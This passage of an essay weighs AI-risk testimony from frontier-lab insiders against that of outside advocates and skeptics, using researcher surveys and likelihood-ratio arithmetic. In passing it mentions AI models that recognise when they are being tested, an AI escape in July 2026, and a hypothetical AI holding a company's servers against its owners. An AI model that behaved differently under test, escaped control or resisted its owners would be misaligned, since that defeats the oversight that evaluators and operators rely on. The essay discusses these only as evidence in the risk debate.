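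Overall, the evidence does not support the claim that outsiders' testimony is less shaped than insiders'. An ordinary lab researcher probably faces more pressure over what she says, while a well-known outside commentator probably faces more pressure over what he can bring himself to believe. A person's role seems to matter more than whether they work at a lab. Chief executives and lab spokespeople face both kinds of pressure because they constantly speak under their own names and depend on the company for their position, while a volunteer who books rooms for a pause group faces hardly any of either.

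### What surveys of the two groups have found

If working at a lab made people complacent, or campaigning made them fearful, a survey might show a gap between the two groups' views. Researchers have surveyed people in the field several times, but they did not ask frontier-lab staff, campaigners and public skeptics the same question in any of the surveys below.

In an early survey from MIRI, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems would not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people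 replied, and their median answers were 20% and 30% respectively.

Bensinger marked each person's employer on a chart but did not compare the employers. The numbers were too small for a useful comparison, since only 27 people named an employer, across five organisations, and nobody named DeepMind. He also warned that people might have given higher answers because they knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high.

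Larger surveys have reached further beyond the safety community. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean for their Harvard audience was 50.5% before Soares spoke. Some of this gap comes from differences in the question and from more than two years of AI progress between the two polls. But much of it probably comes from the audience's choice to spend an evening on a talk about extinction, which had nothing to do with anyone's job.

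Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstated how worried researchers were.

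The largest survey to compare companies with universities leans the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They think public debate dwells too much on extinction. They asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and did not ask for a probability of extinction. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

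Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to be worried about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and none gave environmental damage as their main worry. The sectors hardly differed on most other questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work.

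Researchers' expectations about the technology mattered more than their employers. Among those who thought human-level general AI was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not.

The survey's response rate was only 7.6%, but people who feared extinction would still be a small minority if they were twice or half as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share would be about 2% in the first case and about 7% in the second. But a researcher could think there was a 20% chance of extinction and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. The survey also provides little evidence about insiders in the strict sense, because its "industry" category includes any company whose staff publish papers, and most such companies do not build frontier models.

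Knowledge of the subject does not clearly separate the groups either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This might be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

Lists of famous people's estimates are less useful than surveys, because journalists collect the figures from people who are known for having them, and the figures measure different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% for Yudkowsky and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. With LeCun near zero, outsiders seem to span the whole scale, while Amodei is toward the low end. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios, was the chance that things would go "really, really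 badly", whereas Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for human extinction within ten years.

Even a perfect survey of insiders and outsiders could not show that a job had changed anyone's views, because people move between the two groups. Suppose a lab has 100 employees whose risk estimates average 12%, and there are 50 outside commentators whose estimates average 15%. Ten employees, with an average of 30%, resign and become commentators. The lab's average falls to 10% and the commentators' rises to 17.5%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 7.5 without anyone changing their mind. Hiring can also widen the gap, or narrow it if a lab recruits people because they are worried about safety.

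### What a committed speaker's word is worth

Even without measuring how far people's views have shifted, a listener can work out how a shift would affect the value of their testimony. That value depends on the likelihood ratio of the speaker's statement, which is how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, or odds of one to four. An advocate who has not yet committed herself would warn of a high risk with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is high. If it is low, she would misread the evidence and warn anyway with a probability of 0.3. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so it raises the listener's odds to three to four, or about 43%.

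Years of campaigning might raise those two figures to 0.95 and 0.8, making her slightly more likely to warn when she should and far more likely to warn when she should not. The ratio would then drop to 0.95 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.19, and her warning would move the listener only to 23%. If she instead said the risk was low after all, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, and he would drop to about 6%.

A skeptic's reassurances work the same way in reverse:

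| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the risk is high | Chance of saying it if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate warns, before committing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 43% |
| Committed advocate warns | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Committed advocate says the risk is low | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Skeptic reassures, before committing | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 8% |
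| Committed skeptic reassures | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 17% |
| Committed skeptic warns | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 50% |

A listener should barely change their estimate of the risk from AI when a committed skeptic repeats that it is safe, but should raise that estimate from 20% to 50% if the same skeptic begins to warn about it.

It makes no difference here whether the speaker believes what she says. An advocate whose view has become fixed and an advocate who hides her private doubts would both warn of danger in nearly any circumstances, so their warnings are equally weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

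On these figures, a committed speaker's reversal is much stronger evidence than her usual warnings, but weaker than a statement she could have made before committing herself. If she had looked at the evidence first and said that the risk was low, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.14, and the listener's estimate would have dropped to 3%. Her reversal after committing would be more informative than that only if she almost never reversed when the risk was high. For example, if she had a 1% chance of reversing when the risk was high and a 10% chance when it was low, the ratio would be 0.1.

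The number of speakers can also mislead. If ten committed advocates reached their views independently, their ten weak warnings would multiply to a ratio of about 5.6 and raise the listener's estimate to 58%. If all ten belong to the same group, read the same newsletters and formed their opinions together, the listener has heard something closer to one warning and should stay near 23%. The same applies to reassurances from ten colleagues at one lab. The social circles in the table therefore matter even if they haven't biased any individual.

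The same arithmetic applies to lab employees, but a warning from them may be stronger evidence. Suppose a current employee would warn the public with probability 0.4 if the risk were high and 0.1 if it were low, because she could lose her job for speaking out. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the listener's estimate that the risk is high from 20% to 50%. But if the company gains from looking powerful, she might warn with probability 0.3 even when the risk is low. The ratio is then 1.33, and his estimate rises only to 25%.

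Axios reported that many saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. An extinction estimate of over 10% might make a product sound impressive. The statement that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence seems less likely to impress investors, so at least that part of the post looks like a statement against interest.

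### What a discount cannot settle

All these probabilities are invented. Nobody knows whether years of campaigning raise the chance of a false alarm from 0.3 to 0.8, to 0.5 or not at all, so a listener who dislikes a speaker can always choose figures that make her testimony worthless.

Discounting only one side's testimony has a large effect. Suppose a listener at 20% hears one committed advocate and one committed skeptic. If she discounts both as in the table, their statements cancel out and she stays at 20%. If she suspects only the skeptic's motives and treats the advocate as uncommitted, the same two statements move her to 39%. If she suspects only the advocate's motives, they move her to 9%.

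It is easy to question the motives of anyone who knows the subject well. Kumar and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. They also say that Musk, Altman and Amodei probably aren't lying and have come to believe their own companies' hype. A listener who ignored everyone with a stake would lose the engineers who know most about the models and the campaigners and skeptics who have spent years on the arguments, leaving only people who have never thought about the question.

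The genetic fallacy is dismissing a claim because of where it came from. But the source matters when a listener has only the speaker's word. If a lab employee says "trust me, we have this under control" and gives no reason, the listener can assess only her reliability. If she describes a test and its results, the listener can assess the test, which would be just as good or bad if a pause campaigner had described it.

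Many statements mix observation and judgement. Coxon told Mills that AI models know when someone is testing them and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Other researchers can check this by reading what models write during tests. His fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade depends much more on his judgement. Someone who thinks he has become too pessimistic could accept everything he reports about the models and still reject his conclusion.

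Checking each argument is not a complete safeguard, because a practised speaker can give six sound arguments and leave out five equally sound ones on the other side. To find what is missing, the listener needs an opponent with a motive to supply it. Biased skeptics and advocates are useful here because each has spent years looking for the points the other overlooks.

### What a listener can look for

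Statements from before the speaker took on a role are useful because the role cannot have caused them. Barnett can point to comments from 2023, before he co-founded Mechanize. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had listed his p(doom) as 46% in 2025. When he joined, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. If his estimate is very different in 2028, listeners can compare it with the 2025 figure, although he may also have learned something on the board. An old statement is more useful for detecting hardening if it includes a number or at least a clear level of confidence, since "I was already worried in 2019" could mean 5% or 90%.

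Statements against interest deserve extra weight, whether they cost the speaker money or weaken her case. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and he also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. If he had only wanted to damage Anthropic, he would probably have left that out. A pause campaigner would be speaking against interest if she admitted that a pause might delay new medicines, as would a risk skeptic who admitted that an escape like the one in July 2026 surprised him. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity but weak evidence of accuracy, since people give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. It may also stop being a sacrifice if it gains the speaker a large audience.

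Dated predictions let a listener compare what someone expected with what happened. In 2017, for example, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see a more than 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems. When he ran his survey in 2021, 11 of the 19 people who fitted the description (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question. He published the result next to his prediction and said that it cast some doubt on his original claim, though he thought the field had also changed. A reader can see that he had overestimated how many experts shared his concern, but this did not force him to lower his own estimate of the risk, because the prediction was about other people's opinions.

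A listener can also ask what would change the speaker's mind. Answers such as "proof that AI is safe" or "real evidence of danger" are too vague to use. A good answer includes an event, a date, the probability of the event, and the speaker's new estimate if it happens. An advocate might say that her p(doom) is 60%, that it would fall to 30% if independent auditors could reliably detect deliberately hidden aims in test models by the end of 2028, and that she gives this a 20% chance. For her figures to be consistent, her estimate has to rise to 67.5% if auditors can't do this by then.

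A skeptic might say that his estimate is 2% and would jump to 20% if an AI system kept control of a company's servers for a month despite its owners' efforts to regain it. He might give that a 5% chance of happening by the same date. If it doesn't happen, his estimate should fall to about 1%. At the start of 2029, an interviewer could ask the advocate and the skeptic for their new estimates and compare them with these figures.
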